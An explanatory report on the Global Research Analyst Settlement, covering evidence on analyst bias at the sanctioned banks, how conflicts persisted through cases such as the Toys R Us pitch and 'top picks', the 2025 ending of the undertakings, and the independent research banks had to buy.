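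Lu and colleagues present a more serious challenge. They studied how analysts responded when companies announced earnings far above or below expectations between 1994 and 2005. Affiliated and unaffiliated analysts responded to good news in much the same way. After bad news, unaffiliated analysts lowered their average rating from 3.36 to 3.01 on a five-point scale, while affiliated analysts barely changed theirs, from 3.43 to 3.42. These averages cover the whole period, but the researchers found no significant change in this pattern after the settlement.

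The result fits the reluctance to be negative that Kadan and his colleagues found. It is weaker evidence about the settlement's longer-term effect, because the data end in 2005, when many of the older analysts would still have been in place. The test also covers affiliated analysts in general, not just those at the twelve banks, so an improvement at the twelve could be hard to detect if those elsewhere behaved as before.

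Lu and colleagues use New Century, a mortgage lender, to illustrate the problem. Its earnings for the third quarter of 2006 were 41% below expectations, and its shares fell from about $52 in May 2006 to 67 cents in March 2007, when the stock exchange delisted it. Two investment banks had underwritten $100 million of its securities in 2006, and neither bank's analyst rated it a sell. However, only one of the ten ratings in the month after the bad news was a sell, so these two analysts' ratings are weak evidence of their banks' influence.

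*Analyst Recommendations Respond More Symmetrically to Major News After Regulation FD* (Chen and Palmon, 2022) found that analysts' responses to good and bad news became more alike after Regulation Fair Disclosure and the settlement. Chen and Palmon took this as a sign of less bias. Their finding is compatible with that of Lu and colleagues, since analysts as a whole could have become more even-handed while affiliated analysts remained slower than the rest to downgrade.

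### Why the bias fell

The stock market crash is the simplest alternative explanation to regulation. It can explain much of the fall in buy ratings before mid-2002, but it explains the later changes less easily. Hovakimian and Saenyasiri found that in 1996 and 1997, when the US economy grew by about 4% a year, the average earnings forecast was too high by more than 1% of the share price. From 2004 to 2006, when the economy grew by between 3% and 4% a year, the average error was between 0.1% and 0.5%. They still found a large drop in bias after controlling for economic growth and for features of each company and its analysts.

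A subtler version of this explanation is that the crash removed the temptation to be biased. Agrawal and Chen (2008) found in *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter* that the bias due to investment banking was especially strong during the bubble of the late 1990s, so it might have shrunk afterwards even without new rules. Relative ratings don't rule this out, because fewer deals would have reduced the pressure on affiliated analysts in particular. But the crash hurt the deal business of other banks too, and their analysts remained biased. To explain what Corwin and his colleagues found, the crash would have to have changed incentives far more at the twelve banks than at the rest.

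The improvement could also have come from a change of labels. Kadan and colleagues found that many brokers replaced five ratings with three after the regulations. On the five-point scale, an affiliated analyst who said "strong buy" when others said "buy" was one point above them. With only one kind of "buy", the same analyst would match the others without changing any opinion. Larocque reports that this switch does not explain the results at the sanctioned banks.

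Price targets provide a separate check because they are in dollars and don't depend on a firm's rating scale. *The Impact of Regulatory Changes on the Information Content of Target Prices* compares targets from before and after September 2002, accounting for when each firm changed its ratings. Overall, the optimism in targets almost disappeared after the rules, and it also fell in targets that analysts published without a rating. The change of labels therefore can't fully explain the drop in optimism, although it probably exaggerated the fall in the number of buys and strong buys.

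The requirement to show the percentage of buys, holds and sells in every report may also have affected ratings. Ratings changed sharply in the second half of 2002, which fits this explanation well, although the same rule also began to separate analysts from bankers. But every broker had to follow the disclosure requirement, so it can't explain why affiliation bias nearly vanished at the sanctioned banks and persisted elsewhere.

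That leaves the punishment and the stricter separation as the main explanations for the difference. Corwin and his colleagues favour punishment, arguing that investigation and penalties gave the twelve banks a stronger reason than their rivals to avoid biased ratings. Call, Sharp and Wong (2019), in *Changes in Analysts' Stock Recommendations Following Regulatory Action Against Their Brokerage*, provide some support from routine enforcement. They found that after regulators took action against a broker, its analysts lowered their ratings, in absolute terms and compared with other analysts covering the same companies. The analysts also became more likely than others to downgrade a company after bad news.

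When regulators acted against a broker, analysts at competitors that had escaped punishment also became less optimistic. This spillover would help explain why earnings forecasts improved at all firms. But it makes the contrast between the twelve banks and the others harder to explain by fear alone, since the largest penalties should have frightened the other banks too. Perhaps those banks thought they were too small to attract the same attention, or that regulators had finished. The undertakings may also have contributed to the contrast, because they separated analysts from bankers more strictly than the industry-wide rules did and kept bankers out of decisions on research budgets.

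Older analysts changed more slowly than newer ones, even though all the analysts at a sanctioned bank worked behind the same firewall and had the same reasons to fear regulators. Neither explanation therefore seems sufficient. The older analysts may have kept their old habits and loyalties, or been unwilling to admit that a long-standing favourable view was wrong. Larocque suggests that the long-term improvement reflects a change in culture, hiring or training at the twelve banks.

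New staff can't be the original cause, because other banks also hired new analysts and those analysts were biased. Something at the twelve banks must have changed whom they hired or what new analysts learned. Separation could have done this, because an analyst who joined in 2006 had never helped pitch for a deal or had a banker score their work, and bankers had no say in the hiring budget. Fear of another scandal could also have done it, by making research managers choose more cautious people.

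The available comparisons can't separate the effect of the stricter rules from that of the penalties, because the same twelve banks received both at about the same time. A better test would need some banks that paid a penalty but kept their old structure, and others that separated their departments without being penalized. The firms that adopted the settlement's terms voluntarily might come close to the second group, but a researcher would first have to find out which firms they were and what they changed.

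### Testing one rule at a time

It is even harder to tell which undertaking mattered most. All twelve banks had to introduce the pay rules, the firewall, the ban on pitching and the rest together, so comparing them with other banks shows only the combined effect of the undertakings.

*Equity Research Departments' Internal Review Policies and Analysts' Information Production* (Piorkowski, 2024) examines part of one requirement, the review of "material" changes in price targets by each bank's oversight committee. The settlement let each bank decide which changes were material. UBS said publicly that it reviewed changes of 10% or more. Piorkowski asked the other banks about their policies and got no answer. The SEC refused his request for the independent monitors' reports.

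Piorkowski therefore looked for signs of a threshold in the analysts' behaviour. If analysts want to avoid a review, there should be an unusual drop in the number of changes just above 10%. UBS had such a drop in 2004 to 2006 but not in 2000 to 2002. Morgan Stanley and Lehman Brothers showed the same pattern, and he inferred that they used the same threshold.

After the settlement, UBS analysts made fewer large changes and more small ones. An analyst who wanted to raise a target from $50 to $56, an increase of 12%, could avoid a review by raising it to $54 first and to $56 later. At the three banks, changes large enough to need a review also came out longer after earnings announcements than smaller changes did, and longer than changes at the other sanctioned banks. One former senior analyst told Piorkowski that they had sometimes reconsidered a change because meeting the committee "would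 slow me down".

Piorkowski found little evidence that the reviews reduced optimism. Price targets became less optimistic at the sanctioned banks, but targets that crossed the review threshold were no less optimistic than those that didn't. This suggests that the committees' reviews were not the main reason for the improvement. But the test is incomplete, because banks without a visible threshold may also have reviewed large changes, and Piorkowski did not test the periodic reviews meant to catch ratings left unchanged for too long. A committee could also make analysts more careful before they submit anything, and comparing reviewed with unreviewed targets would not detect this.

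### Accuracy and value to investors

Less biased research isn't necessarily more accurate. If an analyst forecasts one company's earnings 20 cents too high and another's 20 cents too low, the average error is zero, but each forecast is still off by 20 cents. Rules that remove a reason to flatter clients don't make analysts better at predicting earnings.

The GAO found mixed results on whether the reforms made forecasts more accurate or recommendations more informative and profitable, but there were some signs of better reasoning. If analysts believe their own earnings forecasts, they should prefer stocks that look cheap on those forecasts. Before Regulation Fair Disclosure, the GAO reports, the average recommendation tended to favor stocks that looked expensive. This mismatch shrank after the regulation, and ratings began to agree with the forecasts after the industry-wide rules and the settlement.

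Kadan and colleagues found that recommendations as a whole became less informative. Buy ratings became more informative once analysts used them less freely, but neutral and negative ratings became more common and less informative. Barber, Lehavy and colleagues found a similar pattern across firms. According to the University of Michigan, buy ratings from the firms that gave the fewest of them outperformed those from the firms that gave the most by about half a percentage point a month. Downgrades from the firms that gave the most buy ratings did better than downgrades from the firms that gave the fewest, by nearly as much. Ratings seem to be more informative when a firm seldom uses them.

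The results were better for price targets. *The Impact of Regulatory Changes on the Information Content of Target Prices* reports smaller errors and less bias after the rules. Investors also paid more attention to the targets. When a target implied a return 10 percentage points higher, the share price rose by about 0.57% more over the three days around its release after the rules, compared with 0.18% before. The coarser three-point scales, which leave less room to distinguish between stocks, may therefore explain some of the loss of information in ratings.

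How much investors gained from less biased ratings depends partly on how many of them had believed the biased ones. Agrawal and Chen found that, even during the bubble, share prices and trading responded to ratings as if investors recognised analysts' conflicts of interest and allowed for them. In the year after a rating change, stocks rated by more conflicted analysts also performed no worse than those rated by less conflicted ones. This evidence suggests that the market as a whole had little to gain from removing the bias. Lu and colleagues disagree because, in their data, investors reacted the same way to affiliated and unaffiliated analysts after large earnings surprises.

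The average reaction can also hide differences between investors. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007), cited by Hovakimian and Saenyasiri, found that institutions bought stocks rated "strong buy" and sold those rated "buy", while small investors bought both. According to the GAO, De Franco, Lu and Vasvari (2007) found evidence that the settlement banks' allegedly misleading ratings had moved wealth from individuals to institutions. If so, small investors had the most to gain from less biased ratings, even if the reforms did little to make research more accurate.

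## How pressure got round the rules, what they cost and why they were ended

### The Toys R Us pitch

In April 2010 the retailer Toys R Us and the private equity firms that owned it invited ten banks to compete for a role in a planned share offering. Seven had signed the settlement: Citigroup, Credit Suisse, Deutsche Bank, Goldman Sachs, JP Morgan, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley. The other three, Barclays, Wells Fargo and Needham, had not.

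According to FINRA, Toys R Us asked each bank's analyst to present separately on 5 May so it could check that the analysts agreed with their own banks' bankers about the company's value and other important points. An analyst who later published a much lower valuation could have hurt the share price. Each bank understood that its analyst's performance would be a key factor in whether it won a role. FINRA found that all ten banks offered favourable research in return, openly or by implication, at the meetings or in messages afterwards. Some analysts simply spoke well of the company and its offering.

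Toys R Us offered roles to all ten banks and then decided not to go ahead. In December 2014 FINRA fined the banks $43.5 million in total, of which the seven sanctioned banks paid $32 million. The banks neither admitted nor denied the charges.

All this could happen without the firewall failing. No analyst attended the bankers' pitch meetings, according to Davis Polk's *FINRA Settles with Wall Street Banks* (2014), a law firm's note to clients. Toys R Us heard from the analysts and bankers separately and compared their answers. SEC staff had allowed analysts to meet companies on request, as long as the purpose was not to solicit business. Whether the 5 May meetings were allowed therefore depended on their purpose, which keeping analysts and bankers apart does not control. Supervisors might have stopped the meetings, but FINRA found that six of the ten banks, four of them sanctioned, had inadequate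 procedures for supervising analysts' part in pitches.

FINRA enforced the industry-wide rules in this case. In March 2010, weeks before the invitation, a court had removed the settlement's own ban on soliciting business because the industry-wide rules already contained a similar one. We can't tell from one deal how common such meetings were, but every bank on the list took part, which suggests that they considered the request fairly normal or at least felt unable to refuse it.

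### Commissions, access and bonuses

Analysts also had to please the investors who used their research. Large investors such as pension and mutual funds vote on the quality of analysts' work, and use the votes to help decide how to divide their trading commissions among banks. This gives analysts a reason to be useful, but it can also favour optimism, because any client can act on a "buy", while a "sell" mainly interests those who already own the stock, and they may not welcome it.

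Piorkowski found indirect evidence that commissions affected even the oversight committees that the settlement required. Committee reviews delayed analysts' changes to price targets mainly after small earnings surprises, and less after large ones, when clients most wanted a quick answer. He suggests that committees were unwilling to slow analysts down when it could cost the bank commissions. Committees may also have found large surprises easier to judge.

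Company managers could also put pressure on analysts. Banks earn money from conferences where analysts bring investors and managers together, and an analyst is less useful to those investors if a company stays away. The settlement bound only the banks, so companies could still stay away. Toys R Us had even more power over analysts because it could offer or withhold the deal itself.

The third pressure was the bank's overall profit, which the settlement allowed managers to consider when they set analysts' pay. *Regulations and brain drain* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2019) cites pay records from one large investment bank. The bank's median bonus for analysts fell from about $940,000 in 2001 to $450,000 in 2005, after adjusting for inflation, while the median salary stayed near $175,000. The fall is consistent with the ban on paying analysts for deals, although the stock market slump probably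 contributed. Even in 2005 the median bonus was more than two and a half times the median salary, so most of an analyst's income still depended on what managers decided each year. These figures don't show how much of the bonus came from banking profits.

### Top picks

Most large banks dropped the "strong buy" rating when they moved from five ratings to three. Analysts soon began to single out one of their "buy" stocks as a "top pick", usually for the coming calendar year. In December 2012, for example, a Barclays analyst rated five of the eight companies she covered a "buy". She named one of the five, the casino operator Penn National Gaming, as her top pick for 2013 without changing its rating, price target or earnings forecast.

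Birru, Gokkaya and colleagues (2020), in *Who Benefits from Analyst “Top Picks”?*, searched analysts' reports from 1999 to 2016 and found 3,563 top picks by 113 brokerage firms. Analysts named five companies as top picks in 2000, 49 in 2003 and 200 in 2005. Most of the picks came from firms that had switched to three ratings. A company was almost twice as likely to become a top pick if the analyst's employer had underwritten its shares in the previous two years.

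The picks were still good advice on average. Top picks beat stocks with similar characteristics by about 1.33% a month, compared with 0.51% for the same analysts' buy ratings. *Are Analyst “Top Picks” Informative?* (2024), the published version of the study, puts the top picks' abnormal return at 17.6% a year. This result would be hard to explain if analysts had chosen most of the picks to please clients.

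The averages include a weaker group of top picks. Birru and his colleagues compared the quarter that later did worst with the quarter that did best. Banking clients were over-represented among the worst picks, but a banking relationship didn't predict whether a pick would be among the best. Analysts had forecast higher earnings and returns for the best picks than for other buys, but their forecasts for the worst picks were not significantly higher. An analyst who calls a stock the best idea of the year without forecasting more from it than from other buys may well have another reason for choosing it.

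Professional investors seem to have noticed. Share prices didn't rise significantly when analysts announced the picks that later did badly, and institutions bought less of these stocks relative to what they sold. Small investors didn't distinguish between good and bad picks. Sinan Gokkaya, one of the researchers, explained in Institutional Investor's *After Regulators Cracked Down, Wall Street Banks Cleaned Up Their Research* that institutions pay for research and can talk to the analysts, while small investors only get the reports.

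Calling top picks a way of evading the settlement would go too far. Analysts had an honest reason to want the label, because with only three ratings they couldn't show which "buy" they liked best. A bank's clients may also have included companies its analyst already admired, though this doesn't explain why clients were over-represented among the worst picks. Most of the 113 firms were not sanctioned banks, and neither the undertakings nor the industry-wide rules barred analysts from picking clients.

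But the top-pick label did give analysts a way to favour a client without changing a rating. Only about a fifth of top picks coincided with a new, changed or repeated recommendation. The settlement required oversight committees to review changes in ratings and material changes in price targets, but a top pick on its own was neither. A committee might still have looked at it under its general duty to monitor research.

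In the year after an analyst made bad picks, share prices reacted less to that analyst's upgrades and downgrades, and the analyst was more likely to end up at a lower-ranked firm. These penalties limit how often analysts can oblige clients without hurting their own careers, and they don't depend on a firewall.

### Star analysts who left

The reforms cut off a large source of analysts' income, and some of the best-known analysts left the profession. Li and her colleagues studied the careers of "star" analysts from 1995 to 2007. Stars were those whom institutional investors voted into *Institutional Investor* magazine's annual ranking. The share of stars at investment banks who stopped publishing research for clients of any bank or broker rose from 5.1% before the reforms to 11.8% afterwards. Of those who left after the reforms, 31.1% moved to investors such as hedge funds and private equity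 firms, up from 24.1% before.

Lost banking bonuses are a convincing explanation for why stars left. Stars were more likely to leave if they covered industries that brought in a lot of banking revenue, and they did not become more likely to leave firms with little or no investment banking. If hedge funds had simply started paying everyone more, those firms should have lost more stars too.

Their departure probably made published research less useful. Share prices had reacted more to forecasts and recommendations from the stars who left than to those from their replacements or from other analysts covering the same companies. *When Public Information Goes Private* (2025) looks at analysts' departures more generally and finds that those who joined investment funds tended to be more accurate than their peers. After analysts stopped publishing, share prices reflected information less efficiently,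 especially for companies that were complex or had few other analysts. Earnings announcements also produced bigger surprises.

Losing a star analyst was not always bad for investors, though, since Grubman and Blodget were both stars. If some analysts had stayed only because the bank paid them to help win deals, their leaving was part of what the reforms were meant to achieve. The departures are also a weak argument against the settlement in particular, because the industry-wide rules banned the same payments at every investment bank.

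### Slower reports and fewer of them

The oversight committees had a smaller downside. UBS's analysts made fewer large changes to price targets and more small ones, which needed no review. The total number of changes rose, so clients got the same news in more pieces. Reviews also caused longer delays for longer-serving analysts. Piorkowski thinks these analysts may have been reluctant to adapt, which would fit the slow fall in bias among older analysts.

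Accounts from inside the banks differ on whether the reviews were worthwhile. At Morgan Stanley, according to an account Piorkowski quotes, sending reports back "led to analyst grumbling but ultimately resulted in a stronger product". Another account describes a "check the box mentality" at some other banks. The lack of evidence that reviews reduced optimism favours the second account.

In the debate over ending the settlement, its most important drawback was the loss of research on small companies. Mark Uyeda, an SEC commissioner when the agency agreed to end the rules, argued in *Statement On The Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025) that it was "not a coincidence" that Wall Street had produced much less research since 2004, particularly on small and medium-sized companies.

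Separation plausibly reduced coverage of small companies by weakening banks' financial reason for it. Investors trade less in small companies' shares, so research on them earns little in commissions. Before the reforms, a bank could justify that research by the hope of underwriting the company's next share offering. After separation, managers could no longer consider a possible underwriting fee when deciding whether to cover a particular company. Li and her colleagues cite Leslie Boni (2006), whose work suggests that the reforms led research departments to cut coverage.

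But Uyeda's only evidence is the timing. He also mentions another possible cause, that British and European rules now affect US brokers who sell research to fund managers there. In *Time to Move On*, FINRA's chief executive, Robert Cook, supported ending the settlement but attributed the shrinking coverage to "a variety of factors". A fairer test would be whether the twelve banks dropped more small companies than comparable banks did. If coverage shrank equally in both groups, the extra undertakings were not the cause.

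### From a court order to a FINRA rule

The surviving banks first asked to end all the restrictions early, according to Cydney Posner, writing for the law firm Cooley. The SEC accepted only some changes, and the court's order of March 2010 removed parts of the settlement that the industry-wide rules seemed to cover. The order dropped the ban on soliciting business and the settlement's own ban on bankers' input into analysts' pay.

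The order kept most of the structural separation. Bankers still had no say in the research budget or in which companies analysts covered, the two departments still had to sit apart, and the oversight committees stayed. Bankers and analysts still needed a chaperone to discuss a possible deal. The banks also wanted bankers to be allowed to ask analysts about market and industry trends without a chaperone, but the court refused, even though, according to Li and her colleagues, the SEC had joined the banks in seeking looser separation.

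FINRA adopted Rule 2241 in 2015, with the SEC's approval, to replace NASD Rule 2711. The rule bans bankers from reviewing draft research, supervising analysts or influencing their pay, and bans analysts from soliciting banking business. It also requires firms to have information barriers "reasonably designed" to protect analysts from bankers. These barriers can include chaperones but don't have to. In some ways the rule covers more than the settlement did. Firms must manage any important conflict of interest in their research, including those unrelated to banking, and may not release reports to favoured clients first. By Cook's count, the rule covers more than 250 firms that do some research, in addition to the remaining settlement banks.

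In 2017 the US Treasury recommended that the SEC review the settlement and the analyst rules together, to create one set of rules for everyone. The banks filed motions in June and December 2025 to end the remaining undertakings. They argued that Rule 2241 now dealt with the same conflicts, that such a replacement was expected at the time of the settlement, and that a second set of rules for a few banks added cost without protecting investors.

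The law firm Ropes & Gray lists three contacts that the banks described as harmless but forbidden. A banker could not ask an analyst for the dial-in details of a public call, listen silently to an analyst's call with a company's managers, or tell an analyst that a client wanted to meet.

The first is harmless, and a rule that prevents it wastes people's time. The second is less clear, because an analyst who knows that a banker is listening might ask the managers gentler questions. The third is risky. When a banker tells an analyst that a client would like a meeting, the analyst learns that the company matters to the bank, which is the kind of hint the firewall was meant to block. A good reason to relax the rule for dial-in details therefore does not justify relaxing it for all three.

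On 5 December 2025 the SEC (2025) consented to ending the undertakings, subject to the court's approval, which followed. Lawyers gave slightly different accounts of the legal basis. Simpson Thacher's *SEC Agrees to Terminate Remaining Undertakings Under the Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025) reported that the SEC had acknowledged that Rule 2241 superseded the undertakings. In its own, more cautious summary, the SEC acknowledged the settlement's expiry clause and the adoption of the rule, and gave the public interest as its reason for consenting.

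Uyeda predicted that the change would cut costs and increase the supply of research. Simpson Thacher thought it might lead to more research on smaller companies, but that its practical effect might be limited because Rule 2241 contains many of the same obligations. That overlap makes an increase in small-company research less likely. Rule 2241 still prevents banks from paying analysts for their contribution to deals, so the old financial reason to cover small companies has not fully returned. The banks mainly save on chaperones, committees and other compliance work, and it's unclear whether they will spend those savings on research.

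### Levitt's objection and Cook's reply

Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chair, attacked the decision in *The Wall Street Journal* on 21 December 2025, under the headline "The SEC May Make Wall Street Analysts Corrupt Again". As Cook describes the article, Levitt argued that Rule 2241 was inadequate without the settlement and particularly defended the requirement to chaperone communications between analysts and bankers. His example was an analyst at a bank outside the settlement who had improperly tried to win a share offering.

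Two SEC directors, Jamie Selway and Keith Cassidy, replied that the settlement had always been a "provisional" measure and that keeping it would favour "nostalgia over progress", according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Directors Defend Expiration of Global Research Analyst Settlement*. Like the banks, Cook argued that general rules had replaced the settlement as intended, and he added that they covered far more firms. He also drew the opposite conclusion from Levitt's example, noting that FINRA had punished that analyst's employer under its own rules even though the settlement didn't cover the firm. FINRA had also punished several banks that did the same thing in the same offering while bound by the settlement.

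The details of Cook's unnamed offering match Toys R Us, though he dates it to 2014. The Toys R Us meetings took place in 2010, and the fines followed in 2014. The case weakens Levitt's argument for chaperones. The settlement's chaperoning rule was in force on 5 May 2010 but made no difference, because Toys R Us spoke to the analysts directly. No study has measured the effect of chaperoning by itself, so there is little evidence that it was the essential part of the settlement.

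The case supports Cook's argument less than he suggests. The court had already removed the settlement's own ban on soliciting business, so the rule that failed to prevent the pitch was the industry-wide one, which Cook wants investors to rely on. FINRA did enforce that rule, but more than four years after the pitch and with fines of at most $5 million per bank, whereas Citigroup's Salomon unit had paid $400 million in 2003. Corwin and his colleagues believe that fear of punishment caused much of the fall in bias at the sanctioned banks. If they are right, the size of the penalty matters as well as the wording of the rule.

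Cook also says that regulators brought none of their later research cases under the settlement. The undertakings may have been useless, but it is equally possible that the banks obeyed them or that regulators found their own rules easier to enforce. The number of cases also doesn't show how much bias remains, because an analyst can favour a client without committing a violation that an inspector could prove.

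The best support for Levitt is Corwin and his colleagues' finding that affiliation bias nearly disappeared at the twelve banks but persisted at others that had only the industry-wide rules. But their data end in 2009, six years before Rule 2241, so they can't show whether the newer rule works better. Cook's statement that FINRA's research rules "have proven effective" doesn't show this either, because he cites enforcement rather than any measurement of analysts' ratings.

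Both men also argued about a stricter rule than the actual one. The settlement's firewall allowed several kinds of contact between the departments without a chaperone, but Cook writes that, in Levitt's account, every communication needed one, whatever its content.

Who can relax the rules has also changed. A judge could block changes to the settlement, and one did in 2010. FINRA can propose changes to Rule 2241 after public consultation, and the SEC decides whether to approve them. Uyeda considers this an advantage because the rule can keep up with the market. Cook writes that the research rules are "not immutable", and that FINRA was already discussing improvements with its members and planned a roundtable on research.

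The end of the undertakings makes it possible to test the two positions. If Cook is right, affiliation bias should stay low at the former settlement banks and should have fallen at other banks since 2015. If Levitt is right, bias should rise at the former settlement banks relative to the others. The first year of ratings is unlikely to settle the question, because bias took years to disappear as new analysts replaced older ones, and many of the analysts now working without the firewall formed their habits while it was in place.

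## The independent research that banks had to buy

The undertakings also required each bank to give its customers research by outside analysts. If commercial pressure influenced a bank's own research despite the firewall, customers could still see that these analysts disagreed with it. The banks began supplying the outside research on 27 July 2004, according to The New York Sun's *Assessing the Impact of Independent Research* (2005), and the requirement lasted five years.

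### How a customer got the second opinion

Under the SEC's *Addendum A*, each bank had to have contracts with at least three research providers at a time. A provider could not do investment banking or compete directly and significantly with the bank as a broker. An independent consultant, who was not the bank's independent monitor, chose the providers. The consultant had to consult the bank but made the final decision.

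Both the regulators and the bank had to approve the consultant, and the regulators also approved the fee. The consultant must not have had a significant financial relationship with the bank in the previous three years, and could not have any financial relationship with it for three years afterwards. When choosing providers, the consultant had to consider each one's conflicts of interest, past accuracy, cost and usefulness to customers, and whether it had enough other clients to be independent of the bank.

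Suppose a broker at Merrill phoned a customer in 2005 to recommend a software company that Merrill rated a "buy". If there was outside research on the company, the broker had to tell the customer it was available free. If the customer bought the shares, the trade confirmation showed Merrill's rating next to an outside one, perhaps a "hold". Both ratings also appeared on the customer's regular account statements for as long as the customer owned the shares. The consultant decided which outside ratings to print. Institutions with at least $10 million invested got none of this unless they asked for it.

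If a bank dropped a company from its own coverage, the consultant still had to try to keep outside research on that company available for at least another 18 months, or until the five years ran out.

A bank with three providers did not necessarily get three opinions on every stock. The twelve banks had to spend $460 million in total, according to Institutional Investor's *Settling for Nothing* (2005), with shares ranging from $2.5 million for Thomas Weisel to $75 million each for Citigroup, Merrill and Morgan Stanley. Merrill's consultant, Bridget Macaskill, had $15 million a year and wanted two outside opinions on each of roughly 1,275 US stocks. She interviewed about 50 providers and chose about 20 to fill the gaps left by Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Morningstar, two large research firms.

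Lehman's consultant, Mark Fichtel, had only $5 million a year to cover about as many stocks. He used Jaywalk, a clearinghouse that graded analysts at some 200 research firms and picked one firm for each stock. Jaywalk often had only a year or two of ratings to judge analysts by. Critics said this could favour an analyst who had recommended a stock while it was rising and would keep recommending it as it fell.

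### The pressures that remained

The arrangement removed most of the pressures that analysts faced inside a bank. Bankers could not order an outside analyst to change a rating or influence the analyst's bonus, and the bank could not replace a provider its clients disliked. The consultants also had little contact with the banks' research managers. The bank still paid for the research, but it could not punish an unwelcome rating by cutting the budget, because the settlement fixed the total.

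Providers still had some reason to please the bank if they hoped to keep selling to it after the five years ended. The companies they rated could still cut off their access after a "sell" rating.

The outside analysts also faced less public scrutiny than the banks' own. Banks had to publish their own analysts' records every quarter, but not those of the outside analysts. Customers could therefore check whether Merrill's analyst had been right about a stock but usually not whether the outside analyst had been. Fichtel told Institutional Investor that business school professors had graded his choices and found that they were returning 25% to 30% a year. He would not publish the professors' reports or the data, and said that investors "have to make the assumption that I'm doing my job".

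### How many customers used it

The consultants' first reports showed that ten banks had spent nearly $74 million on independent research by mid-2005. The reports' figures on use appear in a press article quoted in *The $74 Million Research That No One Wants*, a post on the stock-market blog Crossing Wall Street. Less than 1% of hits on Lehman's website were for independent research. Goldman Sachs spent $8 million, and its independent research sites had 408 visitors in July 2004 and about 722 in their best month of 2005. Credit Suisse First Boston spent nearly $10 million, and 110 retail customers visited its site in the first year. *The Wall Street Journal* later reported that only 16 retail investors had used the bank's site in one year, according to Scott's *Unbiased stock info may get scarcer*, a report for the radio programme *Marketplace*.

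These three banks had few of the retail customers the research was meant for. Institutional Investor described Goldman and Lehman as having little or no retail business, and Credit Suisse First Boston's consultant blamed the low number on its small retail client base. Macaskill told The New York Sun that Merrill's system, by contrast, recorded more hits on the outside research, all providers combined, than on the bank's own. Merrill's customers mostly dealt with the bank through brokers. In her first report, Macaskill wrote that she had received little feedback from investors but that they appeared to use the reports "extensively".

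Counting website hits also leaves out customers who saw the outside rating on a statement or heard about it from a broker. Catherine Odelbo of Morningstar told Scott that the banks' brokers read the reports and passed them on. Morningstar earned money from those reports, but Credit Suisse First Boston's web traffic supports her account, since most of the 10,000 hits came from the bank's own brokers.

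A survey commissioned by S&P in April 2005 suggests much wider use. It covered 1,032 people with at least $50,000 in stocks, according to Investment Executive. Six in ten customers of the settlement banks said they got stock research from their bank, and 62% of those said it came from an independent source. That is about 37% of the banks' customers. People may misremember where a report came from, though, and S&P was one of the largest sellers of independent research to the banks.

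### Less optimistic but not more accurate

In the years before the settlement, independent analysts' "buy" ratings did better than the banks'. From 1996 to mid-2003, buys from firms without investment banking business beat those from investment banks by about 8 percentage points a year, according to the University of Michigan's *Buying stocks?*, which describes research by Barber, Lehavy and Trueman. Most of the gap arose after technology shares peaked in 2000. But the banks' "hold" and "sell" ratings did better than the independents', by 4.5 points a year.

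Later evidence on Morningstar also suggests that independence reduces optimism without improving accuracy. *Independent Analysts' Estimates of Firm Value* (Allee, Erickson and colleagues, 2017) examined Morningstar's price targets from 2011 to 2015. Share prices reached these targets within a year 79% of the time, compared with 70% for investment banks' targets. The difference suggests that Morningstar set lower targets, which are easier to reach, and not necessarily that its judgement was better. Its earnings forecasts were less accurate than the banks', perhaps because its analysts had fewer resources and less private information. In 2015 they also had less experience on average and covered more companies each.

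Neither study tested the research that the banks had to buy. *Independent analyst research* (Buslepp, Casey and Huston, 2024) compared it with other research by the same providers and found that the settlement-funded research appeared to be of lower quality. Because the providers were the same, the consultants' choice of weak firms can't easily explain the difference.

Quality also fell in the later years of the programme, when providers could no longer expect further funding. Earlier, a provider that did poor work risked losing its contract. Macaskill was willing to replace firms that gave consistently bad advice, and Lehman moved a third of its stocks to a different provider in the first year. That threat would have mattered much less by 2008, when every contract was about to end. Protecting analysts from a bank's influence therefore didn't give them a lasting reason to do good work.

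### After the payments stopped

By April 2009 the banks were paying nearly $90 million a year to an estimated 60 to 70 research firms, according to Time (2009). Integrity Research's *Indy Prepares for Post Settlement Life By Giving Away Research* had reported the year before that fewer than six firms received most of the money. But many of the smaller firms had come to depend on the payments, and the head of one provider predicted that many of them would merge or close.

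Some providers were already moving into work that would have compromised their independence under the settlement. Ross Smith Energy Group, an oil and gas research firm, was going into investment banking, which the settlement barred providers from doing. Argus and two other research firms joined the London Stock Exchange in a scheme to cover smaller companies that were willing to pay for the coverage.

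After the requirement ended, research firms lost income and some closed, according to a Reuters report that Posner summarised in *Independent Analyst Research Fades*. Reuters also reported that spending on independent research would be 24% lower than in 2008. This was only partly because the banks' payments had ended; banks and fund managers were also cutting costs everywhere. Eliot Spitzer, who had led the original investigation as New York's attorney general, said of investors, "People want the content, they don't want to pay for it".

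*Does Analyst Independence Sell Investors Short?*, a law review article, argues that this problem is inherent in the market, because nobody can supply good research to the public at a reasonable cost without funding from a source such as banking fees or trading commissions. The settlement provided a substitute for five years but included no plan for what would follow. Merrill and Morgan Stanley Smith Barney said they would voluntarily keep offering a second opinion, which suggests that at least two firms with many individual customers saw some value in it.

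### What the low use means

One explanation is that customers didn't want the research. A failure at Credit Suisse gives this some support. FINRA found that from December 2004 to October 2007 the bank did not post research from certain providers on 224 companies, and that it took nearly three years to notice. If many customers had been looking for those reports, somebody would probably have complained. But research from other providers was still available for all but 45 of the companies, so most customers who looked would have found something.

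There is also evidence from the same case that banks delivered the research poorly. Between April and September 2007, Credit Suisse failed to make available 32,500 reports that it owed its customers. FINRA fined the bank $275,000, and FINRA's head of enforcement said the bank had undermined the goal of giving individual investors objective advice (Langton, 2009, *FINRA fines Credit Suisse for failing to comply*). Time found that even when the reports were available, banks had made little effort to advertise them. In S&P's survey, 40% of investors had never heard of the settlement. Of those who received independent research from the settlement banks, only 40% knew they could get it at any time.

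The low numbers may partly reflect poor delivery, so they are weak evidence that customers weren't interested. But poor delivery doesn't fully explain them, because the outside ratings were supposed to appear on customers' own statements, where many customers probably ignored them.

Even with few readers, the research could have been useful if it restrained the banks' own analysts. An analyst may be more careful about giving a "buy" rating knowing that a sceptical one will appear beside it. In 2003, Knowledge at Wharton's *Do the Wall Street Settlements Sell Some Investors Short* described this as the theory behind the requirement. Michael Mayhew, whose firm evaluates research providers, told Scott in 2009 that the outside opinions had helped make the banks more objective, and he worried that bias might return without them.

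*The superiority and disciplining role of independent analysts* (Gu and Xue, 2008) found some support for this theory in data from 1989 to 2002. Independent analysts' earnings forecasts were less accurate than other analysts', but the other analysts were less biased and more accurate about companies that independents also covered. If the independents caused this difference, they were useful even though their own forecasts were worse.

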